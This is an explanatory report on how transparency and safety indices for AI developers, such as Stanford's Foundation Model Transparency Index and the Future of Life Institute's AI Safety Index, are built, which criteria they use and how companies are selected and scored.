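# Transparency indices for AI developers: how they are built and how their findings reach the public

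## What a transparency index is and which ones score AI developers

A transparency index for AI developers is a published scorecard that rates companies on how much they tell the public about the AI systems they build. A team led from Stanford University launched the main example, the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), in October 2023. Related scorecards rate how well companies manage the dangers of their systems. The two kinds overlap much of the time because safety raters also rely mostly on what companies have made public.

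A foundation model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. Building one takes so much data and computing power that a few companies make the models that thousands of businesses depend on. Outsiders often know little about how these models are built. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, the hardware, the training data and the training method. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) compares this lack of disclosure to that of social media companies, which had disclosed little about how they moderated content and shared users' data, and the public learned of the harm afterwards.

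Researchers have hundreds of benchmarks that test what an AI model can do or how it misbehaves, but very few regular measurements of the companies that develop the models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this balance is wrong because companies make the decisions that shape the technology.

### The parts of an index

In social science, a composite index combines many smaller measurements into a single score for a complex quality. The standard example is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme uses to rank countries. Human development has no unit of its own, so the programme measures length of life, years of schooling and national income per person. It converts these into three scores between 0 and 1 and takes their geometric mean, (health × education × income)^(1/3). High incomes cannot fully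 make up for short lives, because one low score pulls down the whole product.

Each of the smaller measurements is an indicator. A domain is a group of related indicators with its own sub-score. Education is a domain of the Human Development Index, and its two indicators are the years of schooling adults have completed and the years children can expect. The weight of an indicator or domain is the share of the total score it can contribute. In the Human Development Index, the three domains have equal weight.

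The AI indices have a closer precedent in the Corporate Accountability Index of Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme on technology companies. It ranks internet and telecommunications companies on their published policies on privacy and freedom of expression. Like the AI indices, it names companies and relies on what they choose to publish.

In the FMTI, an indicator is a narrow yes-or-no question, for example whether the developer discloses the size of its model. Bommasani and colleagues wrote 100 indicators and sorted them into three domains. "Upstream" covers the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; "model" covers its properties, capabilities and risks; and "downstream" covers its distribution and use. Every indicator is worth one point, so the domains are weighted only by how many indicators they contain. The 2023 edition had 32 for upstream,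 33 for model and 35 for downstream.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts gives each company a letter grade in each of six domains, and the overall grade is the average of the six. A domain with four indicators therefore counts as much as the one with ten.

People outside the field can understand and debate such a score, and a second edition shows how scores have changed. But Bommasani and colleagues concede that indices can be reductive and overly subjective, since somebody has to choose the indicators, decide how to grade them and set how much each one counts. Stanford's AI Index, despite its name, is an annual report on trends in the field. It is not a composite index in this sense, because it doesn't score individual companies or add its figures up to a total.

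### Transparency, openness and safety practice

The FMTI team uses "transparency" to mean public access to information about a company, its models and their use. Computer scientists also use the word for methods that explain why a model gave a particular answer, which the FMTI does not cover. Openness is public access to the model itself, or at least to its weights (the learned numbers that make it work, not the weights used to calculate an index's scores). Safety practice is what a company does to keep its models from causing harm, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release or protecting employees who report problems.

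A company can release its models openly without being transparent about them. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers, release the weights of their models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. In the December 2025 edition of the FMTI, DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100 and Alibaba scored 26, according to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A user who downloads a model's weights learns little about what data the company trained it on or how many people use it.

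A developer can also score well without releasing its model's weights. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, kept the weights of its flagship model (the one model per company on which the FMTI team bases its score) closed, and still finished in the top group with IBM and AI21 Labs. The five developers with open flagship models outscored the eight with closed ones on average, but their own scores were sharply split. Wan and colleagues report a mean of 81 for IBM and AI21 Labs, and of 30 for DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which have far more influence among open developers.

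The Foundation Model Transparency Index is designed to score what developers disclose, not how well they behave. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a developer that pays the workers who label its training data one cent an hour and says so publicly. It would earn the point for disclosing wages, while a developer that pays $20 an hour without disclosing it would not. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Bommasani also says that the index does not rate corporate responsibility. The team expected readers to mistake it for such a rating and listed that among the risks of publishing it.

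Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is an example of a company with middling transparency but relatively good safety practice. It scored 46 in the FMTI of December 2025, a little above the average of about 41 and less than half of IBM's 95. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's panel gave it the highest overall grade for safety practice of any company assessed, though that grade was only a C+.

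The comparison is also imperfect because the safety grade depends a good deal on transparency. Ten of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index are in the Information Sharing domain, and for most of the rest the panel can judge only what a company has made public or told the Future of Life Institute in a survey. The institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company that does careful work in private will probably get a lower grade than it deserves. IBM's 95 is the highest score in the history of the FMTI, but it doesn't show how IBM would do on safety, because IBM is not among the nine companies the panel graded.

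Releasing a model's weights can raise a company's score in one index and lower it in another. In the 2023 FMTI, the three developers that released their weights were the only ones to earn full points for model access. The AI Safety Index includes an indicator on whether a company stops outsiders from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a company loses most of its means of doing so once it releases the weights.

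### The indices and their editions

Five instruments cover most of this ground. Their scales have different meanings, so a percentage from one cannot stand beside a percentage from another.

| Index | Who runs it | What it measures | Companies covered | What a top score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Researchers at Stanford, with colleagues at other universities | Public disclosure about a company's flagship model and its use | 10 (October 2023), 14 (May 2024), 13 (December 2025) | 100 points: enough disclosure to satisfy every indicator |
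| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute, with an outside expert panel | Safety practices, including disclosure | 6 (November 2024), 7 (July 2025), 8 (December 2025), 9 (July 2026) | A+, worth 4.3 grade points: top marks against an absolute standard |
| Ratings of safety frameworks | SaferAI | The contents of companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risk | 12 (2025) | 100%: exemplary treatment of every criterion |
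| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | Actions that a company could take to avert catastrophe | 7 (2025) | 100%: full credit in every category of action |
| Scoring of the White House commitments | Academic researchers | Public evidence that companies kept voluntary promises made to the US government | 16 signatories | 100%: evidence of having kept every promise |

The FMTI is the only one of the five devoted purely to disclosure. The first edition scored ten companies on information the team found itself, and Meta had the highest score, 54. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) followed about six months later and scored 14 companies on the same 100 indicators. This time the team asked companies to submit reports on their own practices, and the top score rose to 85. For the third edition, the team rewrote the indicators and scored Chinese companies for the first time. IBM scored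 a record 95, but the average fell, which gave Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) its headline. The researchers on that edition came from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for action on the risks of advanced AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. FLI's staff choose the indicators and gather the evidence, and independent experts assign the grades. Seven experts graded the latest edition, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026) website dates the first edition to November 2024, when it covered six companies. The summer 2025 edition (FLI, *AI Safety Index*, 2025) covered seven, and each later edition has covered one more. The French company Mistral was added in July 2026 and ranked last. FLI still listed that edition as the current one in early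 December 2026.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, looks at one kind of document, the frontier safety framework, in which a company describes how it will identify and control catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. Twelve AI companies published these frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve on 65 explicitly weighted criteria under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. When SaferAI released its ratings that July, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explained that a score of 0% on a criterion means the framework does not mention it. SaferAI's earlier ratings, in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, ran up to 5. Anything above 4 counted as strong, and no company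 came close. SaferAI mainly rates the quality of a plan, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework.

AI Lab Watch was one person's project, which Stein-Perlman (2024) described in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as unfunded and unaffiliated. He listed actions that leading developers could take to make a catastrophe less likely, and scored the developers on them. The scores were low. On planning for the possibility that dangerous abilities arrive soon, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind the best score of seven companies, 26%, and gave four companies zero. When he replaced the first scorecard, he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information, though he also thought the numbers were much better than nothing. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

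The scoring of the White House commitments has the narrowest basis, because it covers only what companies promised. In 2023 and 2024 leading AI companies made voluntary promises to the Biden administration about managing the risks of their models, and a group of academics later checked the companies' public conduct against those promises. The companies had agreed to the standard beforehand, which makes it harder for them to call the criteria unfair.

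The organizations that produce these assessments use one another's work. To grade safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence SaferAI collected, but FLI's own panel assigns the scores. FLI also builds on AI Lab Watch's list of publications for its indicator on technical safety research. If SaferAI and FLI both find a company's framework weak, the two findings are not fully independent because they rely partly on the same evidence.

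### How the makers expect an index to work

The organisations behind these indices cannot compel companies to do anything, but the FMTI team still set out to change what companies disclose. Bommasani and colleagues expected an index to do this by turning a vague demand for more transparency into a list of specific items, each with a reason attached, and by showing that most of the items are feasible. In 2023, 82 of the 100 indicators were each satisfied by at least one company, while the highest-scoring company satisfied 54, so every developer could improve substantially by copying its competitors.

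The team particularly hoped that people inside the companies would use the index to press for disclosure. Most large developers have staff who work on ethics and safety, and Bommasani and colleagues suspected that companies were silent on some subjects only because nobody had asked whether to disclose them. A list of indicators prompts companies to consider that question, and employees who favour disclosure can point out to management that a rival scored higher.

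The other half of the theory is outside pressure. Wan and colleagues name policymakers, journalists, clients, consumers and investors as potential users of the results. A business that buys access to a model could insist on disclosure in its contract. Lawmakers could see which information companies already disclose voluntarily and which they withhold, and could adopt the researchers' definitions. Bommasani and colleagues gave the European Union's AI Act as an example. Its June 2023 draft required developers to publish a summary of their copyrighted training data, but the team considered this requirement too vague and proposed its own indicator as a more exact wording. They also looked to legislation because a company that discloses its model's flaws when its rivals do not may put off investors or attract regulators, and a rule that binds everyone removes that disadvantage.

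The Future of Life Institute's index is more openly adversarial. The *AI Safety Index* (Winter 2025) aims, among other things, to help policymakers and the public "discern genuine safety measures from empty commitments", and the institute publishes recommendations for each company by name alongside the grades.

The FMTI team also warned that a company might pick up easy points with minor disclosures without changing its practices, or present a good score as proof that regulators need not look further. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned policymakers in particular against accepting disclosure rules in place of substantive ones, since requiring a company to report its emissions or wages does not require it to improve them. In their account, the gain comes later, when others with more power than a research group act on the information. Stanford HAI quotes Bommasani as calling them "other actors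 with greater teeth".

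## Choosing the criteria

The makers of an index first have to decide which facts about a company count. The FMTI team and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) made that choice in very different ways.

### How the FMTI breaks transparency down

The FMTI team drew the indicators for its first edition from existing research on training data, labour, energy use, safety testing and similar subjects. It rewrote most of them for 2025 but kept them grouped into three domains, which cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use.

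| Domain | Indicators | Topics, with the number of indicators on each |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream: the resources used to build the model | 34 | Acquiring data (12), processing data (3), properties of the data (5), computing power (9), training methods (3), cost and organisation (2) |
| Model: its properties and release | 30 | Basic information (4), access (4), capabilities (4), risks (5), measures against those risks (5), release (8) |
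| Downstream: its use | 36 | Usage data (5), impact (7), monitoring after release (7), rules for the model's behaviour (4), safeguards for those who build on it (5), rules for users (5), accountability (3) |

Each indicator has a name, a one-sentence definition, notes on what counts as an answer and, since 2025, an example of an answer that would pass. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* prints the definitions, notes and examples beside the answers of IBM, the top scorer. (CRFM is the Stanford research centre that houses the index.)

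One of the simplest indicators is whether the company discloses how much data it used to build the model. The notes require a figure in suitable units for each type of data, such as text or images, counting only the data used in training. The sample answer is 3 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), a million images and 500,000 hours of audio. IBM reported 12 trillion tokens and got the point. A year earlier, IBM answered 2.5 trillion to nearly the same question, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024). The notes at that time did not exclude data that a company had collected but never used.

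Other indicators require several facts for one point. For example, a company must disclose the pay of the people who write or label training data, any country where at least a quarter of them work, and what protections they have. In the sample answer, an in-house team in the United States earns $20 an hour, and a contractor's workers in Kenya earn 15,000 shillings a month. A company can also earn the point by disclosing that it doesn't know this information. IBM earned it by stating that it had acquired no new data from human workers.

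The indicator on risk thresholds covers the level of danger at which a company would hold back a model. The company has to disclose which harms it scores, roughly how it scores them, and what result would trigger action. IBM answered that it will delay a release if the model averages below 0.8 on AttaQ, a set of test prompts about violence, deception, discrimination and other harms. The FMTI team gave IBM the point without judging whether 0.8 is a sensible threshold or whether AttaQ covers the right dangers. A company that disclosed having no thresholds would also get the point.

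Many indicators award a point when a company states that it does not do something or does not hold the information. About fifteen of IBM's 95 points are for such answers. For example, IBM earned one point for stating that it has no way of detecting text written by its models, and another for stating that it doesn't work with any government body on testing them after release. It is useful for a customer or a regulator to know that a safeguard is missing, but these points mean that IBM follows fewer of the listed practices than its score of 95 suggests.

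The wording of an indicator's notes can decide whether a company earns the point. IBM gave the same answer to two neighbouring indicators, one on how far its safety training had reduced the model's risks and the other on whether outsiders could repeat that measurement. It said it does not measure risk before safety training because the unfinished model cannot take the same tests. On the first indicator, a company can earn the point by reporting that it "does not mitigate risk in this way". On the second, it would have to report that it does not mitigate risk at all, so IBM did not earn that point. IBM lost its four other points on the overlap between its training data and its test questions, usage by country, its largest business customers, and how often it enforces its rules for users.

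### Why the team rewrote the indicators

After two editions, the team concluded that it had been giving points for useless disclosures. Companies could meet the old indicator on capabilities with "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", and Wan and colleagues did not think it useful to learn that a language model is capable of "text generation". A company now has to list the capabilities it specifically worked on in post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape how a model behaves. IBM passed by listing instruction following, reasoning, code, maths and safety.

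A company's list of capabilities can be short, but to earn the next point, for evaluating capabilities, the company must publish measurements that relate to that list. Similarly, it must publish test results for most of the risks it names to earn the point for evaluating risks. A company that claims to have worked on a problem therefore misses a point if it publishes no results.

The team also defined what counts as a reproducible test, since earlier editions had no clear standard. The company must now release open-source code and the prompts it used, because small differences in how testers run a benchmark can change the score considerably. IBM's capability tests passed because they were public benchmarks that anyone can run with free software. New indicators also cover how the model is built. One requires enough detail about the training data for an outsider to obtain it again where it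 is available, and another requires code for training and running the model.

Two other changes made the indicators easier to satisfy, and both came partly from talks with the companies. Earlier editions asked for complete lists on several topics and companies disclosed nothing, so the team now asks for the top five: the five largest public datasets, the five largest sources of licensed data, and the five main products that use the model. It is lenient about how a company ranks them. Companies probably disclose more this way than when asked for everything. IBM, for example, named four firms that license data to it. But size is a poor guide to sensitivity. A small collection of private or pirated material could matter more to the public than the five largest sources, and a company could leave it out and still score the point.

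The second concession is credit for naming whoever holds the missing information. A developer that rents computers from a cloud company may not know how much electricity they used, but it can now earn the energy point by disclosing what information it lacks and why. When a contract forbids disclosure, the team generally gives the point if the company is clear about the obligation. IBM received the point after disclosing that it pays licence fees to three of its data suppliers and that its contract with the fourth, Webhose, prevents it from discussing payment.

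Giving developers points for disclosing that they cannot obtain information is fair to them and helps policymakers see where to look next. It also makes a company's score a weaker measure of what the public knows. IBM's terms and conditions bar it from seeing how customers use its models on watsonx.ai, a platform it owns. IBM earned three points for disclosing this, on indicators about which distribution channels supply usage data, how much the model is used, and what people use it for. A company that collects such data but keeps it private would not earn those points, though the public would know just as little about how either model is used.

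The remaining changes updated the list with indicators on synthetic data, which other AI models generate for training, and on the protocols that let AI agents exchange messages with other software. Other new indicators cover the company itself. IBM disclosed that 26% of the staff on its model team work under the director of model safety, and that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost an estimated $10 million to build. Companies usually keep such figures confidential, so IBM's answers are some evidence that it is possible to answer the new questions.

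The index's advisory board and three other outsiders reviewed the draft indicators in March and April 2025. The five-member board includes the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. One of the other three reviewers, Nathan Lambert, had been the first author of the most detailed public critique of the original indicators.

### What the Future of Life Institute grades

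FLI's indicators are headings for evidence, and few of them have a yes-or-no answer. The Future of Life Institute sorts them into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; how hard testers tried to bring those out; trials of whether a model helps people do harm; independent review; outside testing before release; rewards for reporting flaws |
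| Current harms | 9 | Results on four sets of safety benchmarks; protection against removing safeguards; watermarking; user privacy; serious incidents; military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible for them |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy for extreme risks; monitoring of models used inside the company; safety research; support for outside researchers |
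| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure; how public the whistleblowing policy is; its quality; the company's record with people who speak up |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions and behaviour rules for models; three voluntary codes; FLI's survey; the superintelligence statement; incident reporting; openness about extreme risks; positions on regulation |

The list mixes disclosure, conduct and test results. Publishing a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives its chatbot, is disclosure, while paying for outside safety research is conduct. The benchmark results in the "current harms" domain measure the model's behavior, such as how reliably it refuses harmful requests.

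The FMTI has one indicator for whistleblowing, which a company can satisfy by describing its policy or by disclosing that it has none. FLI has three, so its panel can assess separately whether a policy is published, what it contains, and what happens to employees. Meta's case shows why this might matter, since a disclosure index can't detect the problem FLI found there. FLI judged the quality of Meta's policy reasonable, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract that forbids criticism of the company).

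FLI's approach comes closer to showing whether a company is behaving safely, which is what most readers want to know. Because companies control most of the evidence, the institute chose subjects on which it could see meaningful differences between them. It left out spending on the security of model weights, a subject it considers critical, because companies rarely disclose it. The FMTI can include an indicator on the same subject because it measures disclosure, so a zero is accurate for a company that discloses nothing.

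One member of FLI's panel called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and FLI agrees that benchmarks miss much of what happens to real users, including self-harm and psychosis associated with chatbots. FLI treats good benchmark results as a minimum. In July 2026 it added an indicator on serious incidents and how companies respond to them, so the evidence for this domain now includes lawsuits and press investigations.

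### Three criteria that invite dispute

The other new indicator in July 2026 was military use. It covers how far a company supplies armed forces or develops systems for them, and the policies and safeguards governing that work. FLI added it to track companies' involvement in decisions about life and death. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. FLI also points to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians and that reports have linked to Anthropic's technology. When interviewers pressed the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about its possible role in one such strike, he conceded that he did not know how the system had been used. He maintained that the use broke none of the company's rules, because a human had made the final decision.

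There is a good case for asking what safeguards a developer has if it cannot tell how an army uses its model. Counting military work as a harm in itself is harder to justify. Someone who believes that democracies need AI for their defence would count some of that work in a company's favour, and evidence about contracts will not settle the disagreement. The indicator also combines the amount of military work with the quality of the limits on it, so it is unclear how a company with large contracts and strict limits should score.

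The panel applied the criterion unevenly the first time it was used, with reviewers explicitly weighing it only for Anthropic, which they criticised for "questionable military engagements". Anthropic had also given up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI, by contrast, has committed to military work "without ideological constraints".

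The FMTI team avoids this judgement by asking only for a company's five largest government contracts, but it may learn very little as a result. IBM received the point after answering that it could not share details of government contracts without the customers' consent.

The second disputed criterion is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. FLI organised the statement itself. It lists the indicator under voluntary cooperation, alongside the G7's reporting scheme, the EU's code of practice and the safety commitments companies made at the Seoul summit.

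The indicator for signing the statement fits poorly in the domain called "information sharing". By joining any of the other three, a company promises to report something or follow some procedure, and outsiders can check whether it does. A company that signs the statement takes FLI's side on a question of policy, and it can sign or refuse regardless of how much it publishes about its models. In FLI's favour, a company's public position on extreme risks is relevant to whether its safety promises are believable, and the institute found that several company leaders' reassurances did not match their lobbying or commercial conduct. But other indicators in the same domain already cover what leaders say about extreme risks and how companies respond to proposed laws. Those would let the panel credit a company that takes the danger seriously but opposes a ban.

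The effect on the grades is probably small. If the panel gave all ten indicators in the domain equal weight, the statement would account for a sixtieth of the overall score. But FLI doesn't set weights for the indicators, so a reader cannot work out how much the statement counted.

The third is whether a company answered FLI's survey. The 35 questions cover subjects on which companies publish little, such as whistleblower protection, the independence of outside testers and the internal use of unreleased models. The best argument for giving credit for answering is that FLI publishes the responses in full, so the public can read them. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026.

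The objection to crediting companies for answering FLI's questions is that cooperation can count twice. A company's answers give the panel evidence that may raise its grades in several domains, and answering then helps it in another. It is also awkward for a campaigning organisation to grade companies on their willingness to deal with it. A company might decline because it distrusts FLI's politics and still give the same information to a regulator. FLI could avoid the problem by crediting only the content of the answers, wherever a company published them.

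### Does the FMTI measure transparency?

The FMTI's first edition came out in October 2023. That month, Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron raised a more basic objection to its criteria in a long post on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models. They argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product rather than the transparency of foundation models.

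Their argument starts from the difference between a model and a service. Researchers make a model once, and can then describe it in a paper and release it for download under a licence that sets out what people may do with it. A company runs a service such as ChatGPT continuously, with terms of use, customer accounts and staff who enforce the rules. The service may combine several models with other software. Many of the 2023 indicators make sense only for a service. One is whether the company tells users that they are dealing with an AI. Another is whether it explains its decision when it punishes a user for breaking the rules, which doesn't apply to a research group that has put a model online for anyone to download, because the group has no accounts to suspend.

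The critics thought the results supported their argument. GPT-4 scored 48 out of 100 in 2023, and got half the available points for "methods" and "model basics", although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it made the model. They wrote that it deserved zero from a researcher's point of view. They also estimated that a project that concentrated on releasing its data, model and evaluation procedures could score as low as 30.

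They also objected to giving developers points for writing about risks. They argued that a gun manufacturer that hands out leaflets about firearm injuries may be doing something worthwhile, but that the leaflets do not make it more transparent.

Much of this is persuasive, but it relies on a narrow idea of transparency. The four critics consider a model transparent if other researchers can inspect and rebuild it. A regulator or a business customer may care more about who uses the model and what happens when somebody misuses it, which they can't learn from how it was built. The critics accepted that a guide to companies as service providers would be "extremely useful" to consumers, but they wanted the FMTI team to call the index that. They also complained about how the index weights its questions and how companies might game it, but their argument about what it measures doesn't depend on those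 complaints.

### The BLOOM-Z case

Lambert and his co-authors used BLOOM-Z as their main example. It is a language model from BigScience, an open research collaboration that had made transparency one of its aims. The FMTI team scored the model as the flagship of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and gave it 53 out of 100. Lambert and his co-authors scored it again and gave it 85.

The four critics had an interest in the result, which they disclosed. Each had worked on the BLOOM-Z project or belonged to an institution that took part, and three of the 19 people who wrote the model's paper were affiliated with EleutherAI. The critics also had to correct their critique because they had first overlooked that the index gives a point for releasing weights. The figure of 85 is best treated as an estimate by the model's supporters. Their individual complaints are more informative because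 readers can check them.

Some complaints are about missed evidence, and anyone can settle these by reading the documents. The FMTI team marked BLOOM-Z as not disclosing who owned the computers used to train it, but EleutherAI points out that the project's paper, linked at the start of the documentation, gives this information. The team also marked it down for not describing its data, although the model's main information page linked to detailed documentation. The critics counted at least seven more points that BLOOM-Z lost for not disclosing rules for users and for the model's behaviour, which they say are in its licence.

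Other objections concern whether a question should apply at all. BLOOM-Z lost points because nobody disclosed how many people it affected or which industries used it. Hugging Face could not know, since people download the model and run it on their own machines. Secretly monitoring them would have been a serious breach of trust. The critics found more than ten indicators that do not fit a model released for research. The zero scores are correct if the index is meant to record what the public knows about a model's effects, but unfair if it is meant to judge how forthcoming the developers were.

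The FMTI team replied to some of these criticisms in correspondence quoted in the critique. On questions about user data, the team wrote that any developer would get the points for disclosing that it "does not store or sell user data". Lambert and his co-authors thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to foresee and deny every possible accusation.

The team kept its position when the 2023 index appeared in a journal. In *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that Hugging Face did not build BLOOM-Z alone, and explain that they wanted to assess Hugging Face "as a company that can be tracked over time". Meta still ranks first with 54, so the team did not accept the score of 85.

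### Which objections the 2025 indicators meet

The new indicators deal with many of the specific complaints, whether or not the critique prompted each change. The most important complaint was about vague answers on how a company made its model. A company now gets the point for basic properties only if it discloses the model's input and output types, size, components and architecture. On the index's website, Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google, Amazon and three other companies earned no points for basic information about their models in 2025. The critics had thought OpenAI deserved a zero for that group of indicators.

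The notes also make scoring fairer to open models. A licence such as BLOOM-Z's counts as terms of use, and a developer that places no restrictions on users earns the point by saying so. Developers get credit for naming whoever holds information they lack, which addresses the complaint that small developers who rent computers cannot know their energy use. The team dropped the indicators on appeals by punished users and on government inquiries, which critics had considered unfair to developers that had never received any.

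The team only partly accepted the critics' position on absent practices. The notes now spell out many of the cases in which a developer can earn a point by disclosing that it does not do something, but the developer still has to make the statement. A volunteer project that doesn't mention a whistleblowing policy because it has no employees would score zero on that indicator, while a corporation with thousands of employees could earn the point by admitting that it has no policy.

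Despite the central objection, the team strengthened the FMTI's commercial focus instead of turning it into a measure of how open a model is to researchers. Wan and colleagues describe it as an instrument for measuring the transparency of AI companies, and new indicators cover organisation charts, product plans and safeguards for business customers. They exclude non-profit and academic developers on the grounds that their practices differ from those of businesses, and Hugging Face is not among the 13 companies in the 2025 edition. With this commercial focus, the team largely removes the unfairness to projects like BLOOM-Z and concedes the critics' description of what the index measures, although its name still refers to foundation models.

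## Which companies are scored and where the evidence comes from

The FMTI team scores only businesses, but there are still many more than it can cover. In September 2023, a report by Britain's competition regulator listed 160 foundation models from more than 50 organisations. Bommasani and colleagues picked ten companies. They wanted the makers of the most influential models, and established firms that they could score again in later years. They also wanted variety, so they mixed start-ups with large technology firms, open models with closed ones, and text generators with an image generator. The choice was fairly conventional, since nine of the ten were also among the 16 companies that the White House and a new industry body had named in AI announcements that year.

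In 2024 the team scored only companies that agreed to write a report about themselves, so the sample was partly self-selected. For the 2025 edition it contacted 23 developers, and seven agreed. The team then added six that had not agreed but that it considered too important to leave out: Anthropic and xAI for the strength of their models, Alibaba and DeepSeek as the leading Chinese developers, Midjourney for image models, and Mistral to represent Europe. Companies that did not take part were therefore treated differently. Microsoft declined and got no score, while xAI wrote no report but was still scored, at 14 out of 100.

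The Future of Life Institute (FLI) mainly selects companies that have released the most capable models, including those that no longer lead but are still investing in new ones. For the July 2026 edition, it consulted the 11 April rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes on their answers. It also considered how long each company had stayed near the top, and it required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The regional rule probably explains why Mistral joined the index. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but FLI kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in research. DeepSeek released its next model, V4, after FLI had made its selection.

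Choosing companies by capability suits an index concerned with extreme risks, since the most capable models are the most likely to cause them. It also means the two indices only partly overlap. Eight of FLI's nine companies are among the FMTI's 13, and the exception is the Chinese developer Z.ai. FLI's index omits IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers in the FMTI, so the two rankings can be compared only for companies in the middle and at the bottom of the FMTI.

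### One model per company

Most developers offer several models and disclose different amounts about each, so the FMTI team scores each company on a single flagship. In 2023 the researchers chose the most prominent or most capable model themselves. Since 2024, companies that write their own reports have helped choose. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) recommends considering which model took the most resources, has the most advanced capabilities and has the greatest effect on society.

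These considerations can point to different models, so a company has some room to pick one it has documented well. In 2024 Microsoft chose Phi-2 and Mistral chose Mistral 7B, both small models with open weights. Whatever their reasons, it is easier to be transparent about a small open model than about a valuable commercial one. A year later Mistral's flagship was Medium 3, whose weights are closed, and the company's score fell from 55 to 18, partly because of the change of model.

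A score based on one model leaves out what a company discloses about its others. OpenAI published the weights of Whisper, its speech-recognition model, along with many technical details, but withheld most such details about GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Only GPT-4 counted towards OpenAI's score in 2023 and 2024. The team's choice to score only the main model is reasonable, because the public has more at stake in it than in a company's side projects, but the result is not an average across everything the company makes.

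The scores also age quickly. Companies settled on their flagship models for the latest edition in May 2025, and the results came out that December. OpenAI's flagship was o3 and Anthropic's was Claude 4, and both companies have released much stronger models since. FLI is less affected because it assesses the company as a whole for most indicators. It looks at current flagships mainly for safety testing and benchmark results.

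### From web searches to company reports

For the first edition, the FMTI team collected all the evidence itself. It counted only what companies had published by 15 September 2023, which excluded press reports, leaks and anything a company told its customers privately. The researchers gathered each company's main documents and then ran a structured web search for every indicator. They gave no point when a company's wording was too vague or when its documentation did not link to the key document.

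The team dropped this method after one edition. Searching took a lot of work, and the team might still have missed documents. It also often had to judge whether a remark about one subject answered a question about another, and companies had no chance to disclose anything new. In 2024 the team therefore asked each company to answer all 100 indicators in writing, assuming that a company knows its own models best and wants a good score. Companies could also use their reports to publish information for the first time, which raised the average score that year by 14.2 points.

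Bommasani and colleagues note in a footnote that already-public information is hardly public in a useful sense if researchers search hard for it and can't find it. The team still gives companies credit for such information when they include it in their reports. This is defensible because the team publishes the reports, so the next reader can find the information in one place.

Written answers also make refusals visible. In 2025 Amazon stated on 33 indicators that it does not publish the information, and Google did so on 30. Google sometimes gave reasons, such as that details of its training data could help someone corrupt that data, or that figures on computing could help competitors work out its methods. A zero based on such an answer is much more reliable evidence of secrecy than a zero based on a web search, which may only mean that the researchers overlooked a document.

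The weakness of the method is that companies have to cooperate, and fewer of them did so in 2025.

| Edition | Companies asked for a report | Reports written by companies | Reports or searches by the team | Companies scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | none | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| May 2024 | 19 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| December 2025 | 23 | 7 | 6 | 13 |

The share of contacted companies that took part fell from 74% to 30%, partly because the team contacted a different set of companies. Wan and colleagues name 11 companies that had taken part in 2024 and were contacted again. Seven of these agreed, Anthropic and Mistral did not write reports, Microsoft declined and Stability AI did not reply. None of the other 12 companies, which had not taken part in 2024, agreed.

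01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI did not take part in 2024. In 2025, Stability AI and Zhipu AI did not respond, and 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. These nine are among the ten companies that ended up without a score, and the paper does not name the tenth.

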